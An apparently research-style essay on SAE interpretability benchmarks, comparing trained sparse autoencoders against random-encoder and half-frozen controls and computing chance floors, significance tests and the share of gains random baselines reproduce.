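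Chanin says that the matched random encoder "passes" all six benchmarks, meaning that it scores well below the trained SAE on each. On three of the six, the decoder alone could account for the gap.

These controls could produce two other patterns on a new benchmark. If shuffling the decoder lowered a score partway and randomizing everything lowered it further, the benchmark would depend on both halves of the SAE, and the two drops would roughly show how much each contributes. If neither control lowered the score, the benchmark would be measuring something that all three SAEs share, such as their width, their sparsity or the texts.

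### How far above chance the floor lies

The random encoder scores 0.744 and 0.745 on probing, high enough that a casual reader might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE, as Chanin warns. To judge these scores, we need to know how well guessing would do.

The chance score on sae-probes is 0.5. The benchmark comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which uses balanced classes in its standard setting.

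Chance accuracy on sparse probing is about 0.5, but this has to be inferred, because Karvonen and colleagues specify only that at least 20% of the texts in a dataset are positive examples. If only 20% of the test texts were positive, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 0.8, higher than the random encoder's 0.744. It would also beat the published averages for probes on single entries of the residual stream (0.65) and on single latents of a larger Gemma Scope SAE (0.722). Logistic regression would rarely do so much worse than a constant answer, so the test sets are very likely balanced or close to it.

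The random encoder's share of the trained SAE's gain over chance is then:

Sparse probing: (0.744 − 0.5) / (0.858 − 0.5) = 68%

sae-probes: (0.745 − 0.5) / (0.881 − 0.5) = 64%

So an encoder that has learned nothing can reproduce about two-thirds of the trained SAE's apparent achievement, mainly because random directions still carry a lot of information about the activations and the probe can pick the best five of 16,384 latents. In the full version of sparse probing, a probe on the trained SAE's single best latent scores 0.756. Five random latents do nearly as well, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

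Because of the unexplained difference in the sae-probes scores, combining the control's 0.745 with the trained SAE's 0.806 from the other table would raise the random encoder's calculated share from 64% to 80%.

### The chance level of autointerp

The autointerp passages are not balanced, so it would be a mistake to use 0.5 as chance there too, even though the judge makes a yes-or-no prediction about each passage. Doing so would put the random encoder's share at 67%, in line with the other two benchmarks.

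Ten of the judge's 14 passages are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "does not fire" gets 10 out of 14 right, for a score of 0.714. The random encoder's score of 0.694 corresponds to 9.7 correct answers, and the trained SAE's 0.790 corresponds to 11.1, only about one more than the judge would get by always answering "does not fire".

The true baseline is somewhat lower than 0.714, because a random passage sometimes activates the latent by chance. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which restates the procedure, each passage is a window of 21 tokens and counts as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its maximum activation anywhere in it. Latents in this experiment fire on 0.76% of tokens on average. If firings were independent, about 15% of the random windows would contain one, and always saying no would score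 about 0.61. But firings tend to cluster in the same texts, and some latents fire much more often than others. Both reduce the share of active windows, so the baseline should be between 0.61 and 0.71.

The random encoder's score is inside that range, so its descriptions may have given the judge no useful information. In that case, the high score comes from the mix of passages, not from random latents being interpretable. At the other extreme, with a baseline of 0.61, the random encoder would cover a little under half of the distance from the baseline to the trained SAE's score. We can't determine from the published accuracy which is closer to the truth.

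Balanced accuracy would help a lot. It averages the judge's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, so a judge that always answers no scores 0.5 regardless of the proportion of active passages. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses this measure, with eight passages that activate the latent and eight that strongly activate other latents. These inactive passages also make the test harder than SAEBench's, because all 16 passages have something distinctive about them and a judge can't do well just by picking out the distinctive ones.

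### Scores of zero, and a RAVEL floor below doing nothing

TPP and SCR both measure a change in accuracy, so an edit with no effect scores zero. Both controls score within 0.004 of zero.

RAVEL is also supposed to measure the effect of an edit, but its controls score 0.29. The evaluator keeps only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model does best. An edit that changed nothing would therefore leave the model's answers mostly correct, so the isolation score would be close to 1, the cause score close to 0, and the overall score, which is their average, close to 0.5.

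Both controls do worse on RAVEL than making no edit. This is probably because RAVEL, unlike TPP and SCR, does not correct for reconstruction error, so a scrambled or random decoder also destroys the attributes the edit was meant to preserve.

The control's score of 0.29 therefore reflects damage from its edits, and comparing against it exaggerates the trained SAE's advantage. The trained SAE scores 0.41 above the control but only about 0.2 above doing nothing. In the full noise study, it had a cause score of 0.655 and an isolation score of 0.736, so its edits disturb other attributes in about a quarter of cases.

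A fairer control would include that correction. Karvonen and colleagues tried it with trained SAEs and dropped it because it often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. That drop is small compared with the difference between 0.29 and 0.5, which is where a control with the correction would probably score.

| Benchmark | Score without any information | Share of the trained SAE's gain that the random encoder reaches |
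|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | About 0.5 (guessing) | 68% |
| sae-probes | 0.5 (guessing) | 64% |
| Autointerp | 0.61 to 0.71 (always "no") | Between none and about half |
| TPP | 0 (no effect) | 4% |
| SCR | 0 (no effect) | None |
| RAVEL | About 0.5 (no edit) | None, as it scores lower |

### Too few runs to settle TPP

On TPP, the trained SAE's mean is 23 times the random encoder's, which sounds decisive. But the trained SAE's three runs have a spread of 0.029, two-thirds as large as the difference between the means. Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that they are equally noisy. Treating the spreads as standard deviations, it gives:

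t = (0.046 − 0.002) / √(0.029²/3 + 0.004²/3) = 0.044 / 0.0169 = 2.60

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the three runs of the trained SAE. The test therefore has only 2.1 degrees of freedom, and t has to exceed about 4.2 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.026 to 0.114. The comparison with the permuted decoder also gives a p-value of about 0.12. If the reported spreads are standard errors rather than standard deviations, the evidence is weaker.

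The other five differences between the trained SAE and the random encoder are clearly significant. The weakest, on SCR, has a p-value of about 0.005 and remains significant after correcting for six tests.

The trained SAE very probably scores higher than the control on TPP, but three runs were too few to establish it. Chanin's noise study scored the same trained SAE at 0.037 ± 0.015 over five runs. The two sets of runs should be comparable, because Chanin does not list TPP among the reduced benchmarks. Testing those five runs against the control's three gives t = 4.9 and a p-value of about 0.005.

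Deleting more latents would also reduce the noise. With 500 deleted instead of ten, the trained SAE's TPP score is 0.400 ± 0.006, but the diagnostic table has no control scores at that setting. Chanin recommends against using TPP at all, for reasons that relate more to comparing trained SAEs with each other.

### Reporting the distance above the floor

The simplest improvement is to report the control's score next to the SAE's, with a confidence interval for the difference. Both scores have to come from the same tasks, settings and number of runs.

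A difference of 0.1 can be large on one benchmark and small on another, so it also helps to show how much room for improvement there was:

(S − F) / (C − F)

Here S is the trained SAE's score, F is the floor set by its matched control, and C is the ceiling, the best score any method could reasonably reach. SCR already has this form, with the biased classifier as its floor and the oracle as its ceiling. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues provide a ceiling of 0.87, reached with a method that learns both the directions and the mask from labelled examples.

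For probing, a good ceiling would be the score of a probe trained on the whole activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes generally did better than probes on SAE latents. Chanin's table doesn't include this score, so the calculation below uses a ceiling of 1 for both probing benchmarks and for autointerp. This understates how well the SAE does, because some tasks can't be solved perfectly. For example, one of the 113 datasets in sae-probes is for predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

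| Benchmark | Trained SAE minus random encoder | 95% interval | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.114 | 0.097 to 0.131 | 45% |
| sae-probes | 0.136 | 0.129 to 0.143 | 53% |
| Autointerp | 0.096 | 0.071 to 0.121 | 31% |
| TPP | 0.044 | −0.026 to 0.114 | No clear ceiling |
| SCR | 0.210 | 0.148 to 0.272 | 21% |
| RAVEL | 0.406 | 0.398 to 0.414 | 70% |

The probing scores look much less impressive than 0.858 and 0.881 suggested. RAVEL looks best, but its 70% share depends on the damaged floor and falls to 53% if the floor is instead 0.5, the score for making no edit. The intervals include benchmark noise but not variation between random encoders.

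Other researchers have started to report SAE measurements this way. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* tests whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same decoder directions, and reports each similarity score alongside the score of random dictionaries on the same metric. In some runs with limited compute, the reconstruction error seemed to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. The raw similarity score would not have revealed this, because even random dictionaries have some similarity when the metric pairs each direction with its best match.

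A floor applies only to the width, L0, layer and tasks it was measured on, so two SAEs with different L0s each need their own control. Autointerp floors are especially hard to reuse. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested four kinds of autointerp score on two language models and found that choices in the scoring procedure affected the results more than the SAE's architecture did. The detection score, which SAEBench uses, was the most stable of the four, but researchers should still score the control and the SAE with the same procedure, including the same judge and mix of passages.

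## Why a random encoder scores above chance

Chanin's matched random encoder scored about 0.74 on both probing benchmarks, where guessing gets 0.5. Three things could raise its score. Random directions preserve much of the information in an activation vector, the probe picks the most useful latents out of thousands, and text has regularities that show up in the activations of almost any network. The first two effects can be proved in idealized settings. Chanin measured only the combined effect of all three, so any claim about how much each contributes on Gemma-2-2B is conjecture.

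### Random directions preserve information

According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), the distances between points in a set can be closely approximated from their positions along enough randomly chosen directions. The number of directions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points and doesn't depend on the dimension of the original space. For 10,000 points, about 7,900 random directions are enough to keep the error in squared distance to at most 10%.

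A random encoder's pre-activations are random linear measurements of the input vector. Chanin's control takes 16,384 of them from a vector with 2,304 entries, which is enough to recover the vector exactly from the pre-activations, before any threshold is applied.

The threshold sets more than 99% of these numbers to zero, and the lemma doesn't cover that step. Some similarity remains afterward because two similar vectors tend to exceed the threshold along the same random directions. In an idealized encoder with Chanin's width and L0, two perpendicular activation vectors of typical length share about one active latent out of 125. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 share about 14, and two with a cosine of 0.9 share about 66. So if biographies of nurses produce similar activation vectors, they also activate overlapping sets of random latents.

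Computer vision researchers observed this long before SAEs. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated learning a dictionary of small visual patterns from using it to encode images for classification. They compared many combinations of the two steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 1,600 dictionary entries and an encoder that subtracted a threshold and set negative results to zero, their best learned dictionary reached 79.4% accuracy. A dictionary of patches cut at random from the training images reached 78.1%, and one filled with random numbers reached 73.2%.

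They concluded that the encoding mattered more than the dictionary, which only had to cover the input space roughly. But the near tie was between learned dictionaries and random patches, which are samples of real data. Dictionaries of random numbers are more like a random encoder, and they scored about six points lower. The classifier also received all 12,800 features for each image, while a sparse probe in Chanin's test received five. The experiment is good evidence that a random code contains the information needed for classification, but it doesn't show that a handful of random units would be enough.

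### Picking the best of thousands

A random encoder has so many directions that a few are bound to align roughly with the difference between the classes. A sparse probe picks these out because it uses the latents most closely related to the label. These latents must separate the classes slightly, because any that matched the training labels only by coincidence would fall to chance (0.5) on held-out texts.

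A toy calculation shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose activations from two equally common classes form two round Gaussian clouds whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart. If a latent's direction has a cosine of c with the line between the centres, the centres are 4c standard deviations apart along that direction. The best cutoff is halfway between them, so the accuracy is Φ(2c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A perfectly aligned latent has c = 1 and an accuracy of Φ(2) = 0.98.

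The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of 16,384 such cosines, ignoring sign, is typically about 4.1 standard deviations from zero. In 2,304 dimensions, this largest cosine is 4.1/48, or 0.085, which gives an accuracy of 0.57. In 100 dimensions, it is about 0.40 and the accuracy is 0.79. The table also includes an intermediate case and the accuracy of a probe that combines the five best latents.

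| Dimensions | Average random latent | Best of 16,384 | Five best combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 600 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Chanin's control scored close to the 0.75 in the middle row, but this doesn't mean that Gemma's activations have 600 dimensions. The separation of 4 standard deviations was arbitrary, and with a smaller separation, fewer dimensions would give the same accuracy.

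In a space with thousands of dimensions, whatever a random latent contributes comes from a slight alignment with the concept's direction, because a close alignment is extremely unlikely. Korznikov and colleagues use a bound under which a random direction in n dimensions has a cosine of at least t with a given direction with probability at most exp(−nt²/2). In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 16,384 random directions reaches a cosine of even 0.2 is below one in a quadrillion.

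Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, since with tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance. Their experiments don't isolate this effect, because they always used 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. In the toy model, dictionary size has only a small effect. In 100 dimensions, going from 16,384 latents to 73,728, the width they used for Gemma, raises the best latent's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.80, and cutting the number to a tenth lowers it to 0.75. The number of dimensions matters much more.

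### How many dimensions the activations use

Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, but the relevant number is their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which they vary substantially. If nearly all the variation lies in 100 directions, a random latent's pre-activation varies almost entirely with the part of its direction inside those 100 dimensions. Within them, the best of 16,384 latents has a cosine of about 0.40 with the concept. Activations concentrated in few dimensions should therefore raise the floor, provided the difference between the classes also lies in those dimensions.

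A common measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The λ's are the variances along the principal components. When all are equal, the ratio is d. In a 100-dimensional space where one component has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, the ratio is about 4.

A first test would be to measure this ratio at several layers and in several models, and compare it with the random encoder's score at each. But labels may also be easier to read at some layers than at others. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK encoders with frozen random directions scored 0.638 on single-latent probing at layer 12 and 0.722 at layer 19. The fully trained SAE improved by about the same amount, from 0.721 to 0.806, so a lower effective dimension at layer 19 is only one possible explanation for the random encoders'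 higher score there.

A stronger test would be to whiten the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction without losing information. The researcher would then encode the whitened vectors with random directions, recalibrate the threshold to the same L0 and repeat the probing. If concentration in a few dimensions explains the floor, the score should drop. If the score rises instead, the labels probably depend on directions with little variance, which whitening amplifies.

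Some evidence suggests that concentrating latents in the activations' dominant dimensions does not always raise the score. Sampling encoder directions from the activations' covariance concentrates the latents in those dimensions more than isotropic sampling does. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two kinds of frozen encoder on Gemma in eight probing comparisons, covering two layers, two SAE designs and two probe sizes, and the covariance-sampled encoder scored lower in seven. On layer 12, for example, a five-latent probe on a BatchTopK encoder scored 0.682 with covariance sampling and 0.731 with isotropic sampling.

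One likely reason is that the directions with the most variance don't always separate nurses from professors. Covariance sampling also produces many near-duplicate latents, which leaves the probe with fewer distinct candidates. Coates and Ng's random patches did well even though they were drawn from the data, but Coates and Ng had whitened their inputs first, so no direction dominated. The advantage of patches over random numbers must have come from structure in the images beyond their covariance.

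Averaging over tokens is another possible explanation for the high floor. The table above assumes that the probe receives a latent's exact pre-activation, but a sparse latent is almost always at zero. In 2,304 dimensions, with a threshold of 2.43 standard deviations as in the calibration example, the best latent fires on about 1.2% of tokens in one class and 0.5% in the other, which gives an accuracy barely above 0.50 on a single token. However, the standard sparse-probing benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text. Counting how often the same latent fires in 100 independent tokens would raise the accuracy to 0.66. The actual gain would be smaller, because tokens from one text are not independent and not all of them indicate the label. Repeating the benchmark with texts cut to different lengths would show how much of the floor depends on this averaging.

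### Structure that does not come from training the language model

Even an untrained network preserves some of the structure of its input. For example, a transformer with random weights gives the word "tasks" related activation vectors in two different documents, because both start from the same token embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model and then trained the SAE normally, which is the reverse of a random-encoder control. Their experiment shows how many interpretable-looking latents SAE training can produce from activations that reflect no learning by the language model.

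They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at many layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, kept 32 active per token, and trained on 100 million tokens of web text and other documents. The SAEs were trained on five versions of each model:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
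| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained one |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but the trained input and output embeddings stay |
| Step 0 | The original weights from before Pythia's training began |
| Control | The model stays trained, but each token's embedding is fresh random noise every time it appears |

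In the control, even two occurrences of the same token have unrelated embeddings. In the other randomized versions, including the one with random embeddings, each token still has one fixed embedding.

For autointerp, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one. They scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which a judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks match the latent's activations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

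Trained and randomized models had close scores across model sizes and layers, and both were far from the control's. The later version of the paper also includes detection scoring, the method that SAEBench uses, and the trained and randomized models had similar curves there too. Explained variance and other standard measures were also broadly similar, although the similarity varied with the layer and the type of randomization. Increasing the training data to a billion tokens didn't change the pattern in the two models where this was tested.

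Autointerp scores also did not reflect some large differences in SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as activation dimensions and four latents active per token. These SAEs were clearly worse than the full-sized ones at reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, but their autointerp scores were similar.

### Where the structure could come from

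Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The text may already have sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may create or amplify such structure themselves.

A single layer without a nonlinearity preserves sparse structure in its input. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz plus noise, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = WDz plus transformed noise. This changes the feature directions but leaves the sparse coefficients z the same. An SAE trained on the output therefore has the same coefficients to recover as one trained on the input.

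The experiment for the nonlinear case passed two sets of artificial 256-dimensional vectors through a random two-layer network. The first set was built from 512 features, with about five active at a time. The second was Gaussian, with matching mean and spread but no sparse features. Before the network, SAEs could represent the feature-based vectors much more sparsely than the Gaussian ones at the same explained variance. After the network, the gap was far smaller, and SAEs could represent the outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian. This supports the idea that random networks can add sparse structure.

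Results on word vectors were similar. Real word vectors were only somewhat easier to encode sparsely than Gaussian ones, and both became easier to encode after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in full transformers. The control failed, which at least shows that random layers alone do not produce describable latents, and that tokens must also map consistently to their embeddings.

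### Latents for single tokens

Equal autointerp scores would mean less if latents from random models were easier to describe than those from trained models. A latent that fires only on the word "papers" can be described in one word, while a latent for sarcasm might need several sentences and a judge who can recognize sarcasm.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over the vocabulary. They took the passages that activated a latent most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting shares:

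H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation on token t. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits.

Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was generally lower in randomized models and did not rise in the same way. The control had the highest entropy throughout.

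For example, one latent from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes, tracking the word regardless of its meaning. By contrast, a latent from layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies, which at least suggests a topic. The trained model also had single-word latents, such as one for "Security" at layer 0.

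The best evidence that single-token latents inflate the scores is a latent-by-latent comparison of token entropy and autointerp scores in Pythia-6.9B. In the randomized models, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens had worse scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some high-entropy latents had good descriptions. In the control, latents had high entropy and poor scores, but the two weren't clearly related. The randomized models' good scores came mainly from latents tied to a few tokens, a difference from the trained model that the average scores don't show.

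Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstractness because a latent that fires on an incoherent mixture of words also has high entropy, as the control shows. High entropy therefore suggests abstraction only when the description also predicts the latent's activations well. Comparing autointerp scores between trained and random models at equal entropy would be a fairer test than comparing overall averages.

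The paper's title and conclusion changed as this distinction became more prominent. The first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, attributes the problem to the metrics. It concludes from a latent-by-latent analysis that only the trained transformers produced more complex semantic features. This later, softer conclusion fits the evidence better because two very different sets of latents can have the same average score.

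The problem would remain without written descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five passages, four of which activate a latent, and ask which one doesn't belong. They highlight the activating tokens, so if a latent fires on a single word, the judge could find the odd passage by noticing the same word marked in the other four. They also tried a small embedding model that compares whole passages and makes poor use of the highlighting. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments, compared with 0.84 for a large language model that could use the highlighting. The embedding model's small size may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that judges rely heavily on the activating token to recognize a latent.

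### From random transformers back to random encoders

A random encoder cannot learn single-token directions as a trained SAE can, so Heap and colleagues' results apply to it only indirectly. The same structure can still raise its scores, because occurrences of one token tend to have similar activation vectors, and similar vectors activate overlapping sets of random latents. A random latent may therefore fire mostly on a few groups of related tokens. In Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK encoder with frozen random directions and learned thresholds, roughly 30% of latents had autointerp scores above 0.7, where guessing gets 0.5. This is consistent with the explanation above, but they did not measure how many of those latents depended on single tokens.

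Token-level clues could also explain part of why a random encoder scores above chance on sparse probing. Common words are enough to identify French text or Python code, and the word "patients" in a biography suggests a medical profession. Karvonen and colleagues' classifiers reached 84% accuracy on an untrained Pythia-1B, which fits this explanation because that language model had learned nothing.

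The direct test would be to run a matched random encoder on a transformer with random weights. Any score above chance would have to come from the text, the architecture, and the probe's selection of latents. If that score were close to the 0.74 that Chanin measured on the trained Gemma, Gemma's learned features would contribute little to the baseline. A probe on word counts would also be useful, because it would show how many of the labels one can predict without a neural network.

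## Controls that train the other half of the autoencoder

Both halves of Chanin's matched control are random, so its low scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL could come from the decoder alone. Korznikov and colleagues ran experiments that can separate the effects of the two halves, holding one half of an SAE at or near its random start and training the other as usual. They reported that the results match those of fully trained SAEs, which is true for some combinations of control and benchmark but not for most.

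### Training with one half frozen

The frozen-decoder control trains only the encoder, and the frozen-encoder control trains only the decoder and the firing thresholds. The soft-frozen decoder control trains the encoder freely but lets the decoder directions turn by at most 37 degrees.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these controls on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B (32 layers). The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The 500 million training tokens came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The controls and the trained SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, with the same hyperparameters.

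The main experiments used BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Those at an L0 of 160 used three training seeds to measure how much the scores vary. The table gives the BatchTopK averages at that setting. The frozen decoder uses covariance sampling and the other two controls use isotropic sampling, as the paper recommends.

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
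|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.493 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
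| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.492 |
| Llama, 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

On layer 12 of Gemma, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder and trained encoder scores higher on probing than the one with a frozen encoder and trained decoder (0.797 versus 0.731 at k = 5), but lower on RAVEL (0.554 versus 0.641). This pattern doesn't hold in Llama, where the frozen encoder scores higher on probing too.

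Freezing the decoder hurts probing even though probes don't use the decoder, probably because the encoder is trained for reconstruction. A latent lowers the loss by firing when its decoder direction helps reconstruct the input, so if that direction is random, the encoder learns to detect inputs that happen to contain it.

JumpReLU SAEs gave results broadly similar to those for BatchTopK. On layer 12, an isotropic frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on single-latent probing (0.702 versus 0.704) but scored well below it with five latents (0.771 versus 0.843). A smaller test of TopK SAEs on the same layer also gave similar results.

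The controls had their best results at the other L0 values on layer 12. At an L0 of 225, the BatchTopK frozen decoder reached 0.70 on single-latent probing, the same as the trained SAE, while the frozen encoder reached 0.65. At an L0 of 320, the soft-frozen decoder scored as high as 0.78 on RAVEL, above the trained SAE's 0.72 to 0.74.

### Autointerp scores of half-random SAEs

For autointerp, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 live latents from each SAE at an L0 of 160. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of its top passages. A second copy of the model judged whether each of 100 new passages activated the latent; half did. Because of the even split, a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, which makes these scores easier to interpret than SAEBench's.

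The fully trained BatchTopK SAE had an average autointerp score of 0.90, and the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder had 0.87 or 0.88 (the abstract and the body of the paper differ). The gap is small, but autointerp doesn't use the decoder, and the encoder of the soft-frozen control was free to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence about how interpretable random latents are.

The frozen encoder is the relevant control for that question, and it did much worse. Even if the roughly 30% of its latents that scored above 0.7 had perfect scores and the rest scored exactly 0.7, the average would be only 0.79.

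Korznikov and colleagues also read the passages for some of the best-scoring latents. One latent of the frozen encoder fired on names of sports teams, and latents of the soft-frozen decoder fired on words for kindness and on expressions about future events and deadlines. These examples show that a half-random SAE can contain latents with a clear theme, but not how common such latents are, because they were drawn from the best-scoring ones.

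### Do the controls match trained SAEs?

The paper's abstract claims that the controls "match" trained autoencoders based on three comparisons, with the control's score first: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL). The control scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single control achieved all three scores, since the soft-frozen decoder got 0.659 on probing and the frozen decoder got 0.554 on editing. None of the three scores comes from the frozen encoder, the control most like a random encoder.

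Korznikov and colleagues later added one-sided Welch tests of whether the trained SAE scores higher than each control. They tested two SAE designs on three layers against five controls (counting both sampling methods for the frozen encoder and decoder), which gives 30 comparisons per benchmark. The trained SAE scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on editing.

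The soft-frozen decoder accounts for many of the exceptions. Judging by the published means and spreads, the trained SAE significantly outperformed it in only two of six comparisons on probing and in none on editing. The trained SAE outperformed the fully frozen controls in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on editing.

The remaining cases are not all ties, since with three seeds even a sizeable gap can fail to reach significance. On layer 19 of Gemma, for example, the trained BatchTopK SAE beat the soft-frozen control by 0.048 on single-latent probing, more than the 0.03 in the abstract, but the scores varied too much between seeds for the test to detect the difference. Showing that two SAEs match would require more seeds and a maximum difference, set in advance, that still counts as a match.

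The trained SAE's advantage is clearer when probing with five latents, where the same Welch test on the published scores favors it in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions are comparisons with soft-frozen decoders on Llama. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge the larger gaps with five latents and suggest that the frozen controls are less effective at combining complementary latents.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these five-latent gaps are between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained SAE's score for the best control in each case. These percentages understate the gaps because guessing already scores 0.5. On layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.797 is 6% below the trained SAE's 0.849, but its gain over chance is 15% smaller. The frozen encoder's gain is 34% smaller.

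Explained variance can mislead in a similar way. The scores of the soft-frozen decoder (0.785) and the trained SAE (0.852) look close, but the soft-frozen decoder leaves 45% more variance unexplained (0.215 versus 0.148).

### Editing scores close to the floor

RAVEL scores barely differ between good and bad SAEs on two of the three layers. The clearest evidence is a control that failed to train. On Llama, the JumpReLU frozen decoder with covariance sampling ended with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, which is chance. Its code evidently carried no information, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL, only 0.042 below the fully trained SAE's 0.527.

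The score of 0.485 is the average of a cause score and an isolation score. An SAE that produces the same output for every token can't transfer "Japan" from the Tokyo token to the Paris token, so its cause score should be close to zero. Its isolation score must then be about 0.97, which means the model still answered questions about Paris almost as before after the evaluator replaced the vector for "Paris" with an uninformative one.

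A likely explanation is that by layer 16 the model has already copied information about the city to later tokens, where an edit at the city's own token can't change it. Layer 19 of Gemma seems to have the same problem. All the fully frozen controls there scored between 0.491 and 0.494, and the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51.

Near-ties on those layers are therefore uninformative. At layer 19 the entire range of scores is 0.02, so scoring within 0.02 of the trained SAE doesn't show that a control is competitive. Some of the differences are still statistically significant because scores near the floor vary so little.

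Only layer 12 of Gemma leaves enough room for a real test. There, the fully frozen controls in the table score 0.08 to 0.17 below the trained SAE, while the soft-frozen decoder scores slightly above it. The case that controls match the trained SAE on causal editing therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder and on how much it can learn.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can turn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder has almost no chance of representing the model's true features. A soft-frozen latent can point exactly along a true feature's direction f only if its random start has a cosine of at least 0.8 with f. By the exponential bound on random cosines, the chance of this in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is at most about 10⁻³²⁰. Multiplying by the number of latents, 73,728, shows that the chance that any of them can reach f is at most about 10⁻³¹⁶.

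The bound is correct, but it only rules out an exact match. A latent can move a long way toward f without arriving. Let s be the latent's random start. In 2,304 dimensions, s is almost certainly close to perpendicular to f, so the latent can turn to

w = 0.8 s + 0.6 f

This direction has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with f is 0.6. The best of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with f. Turning that best direction as far toward f as the constraint allows raises its cosine with f to 0.67.

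The difference is even larger in squared length. The best random direction has less than 1% of its squared length along f before turning and about 45% after.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95, a sensible way to test how much turning the control needs. The table shows what each limit allows.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest turn | Reachable cosine with f, from a perpendicular start | Reachable cosine with f, from the best of 73,728 starts |
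|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0° | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.67 |

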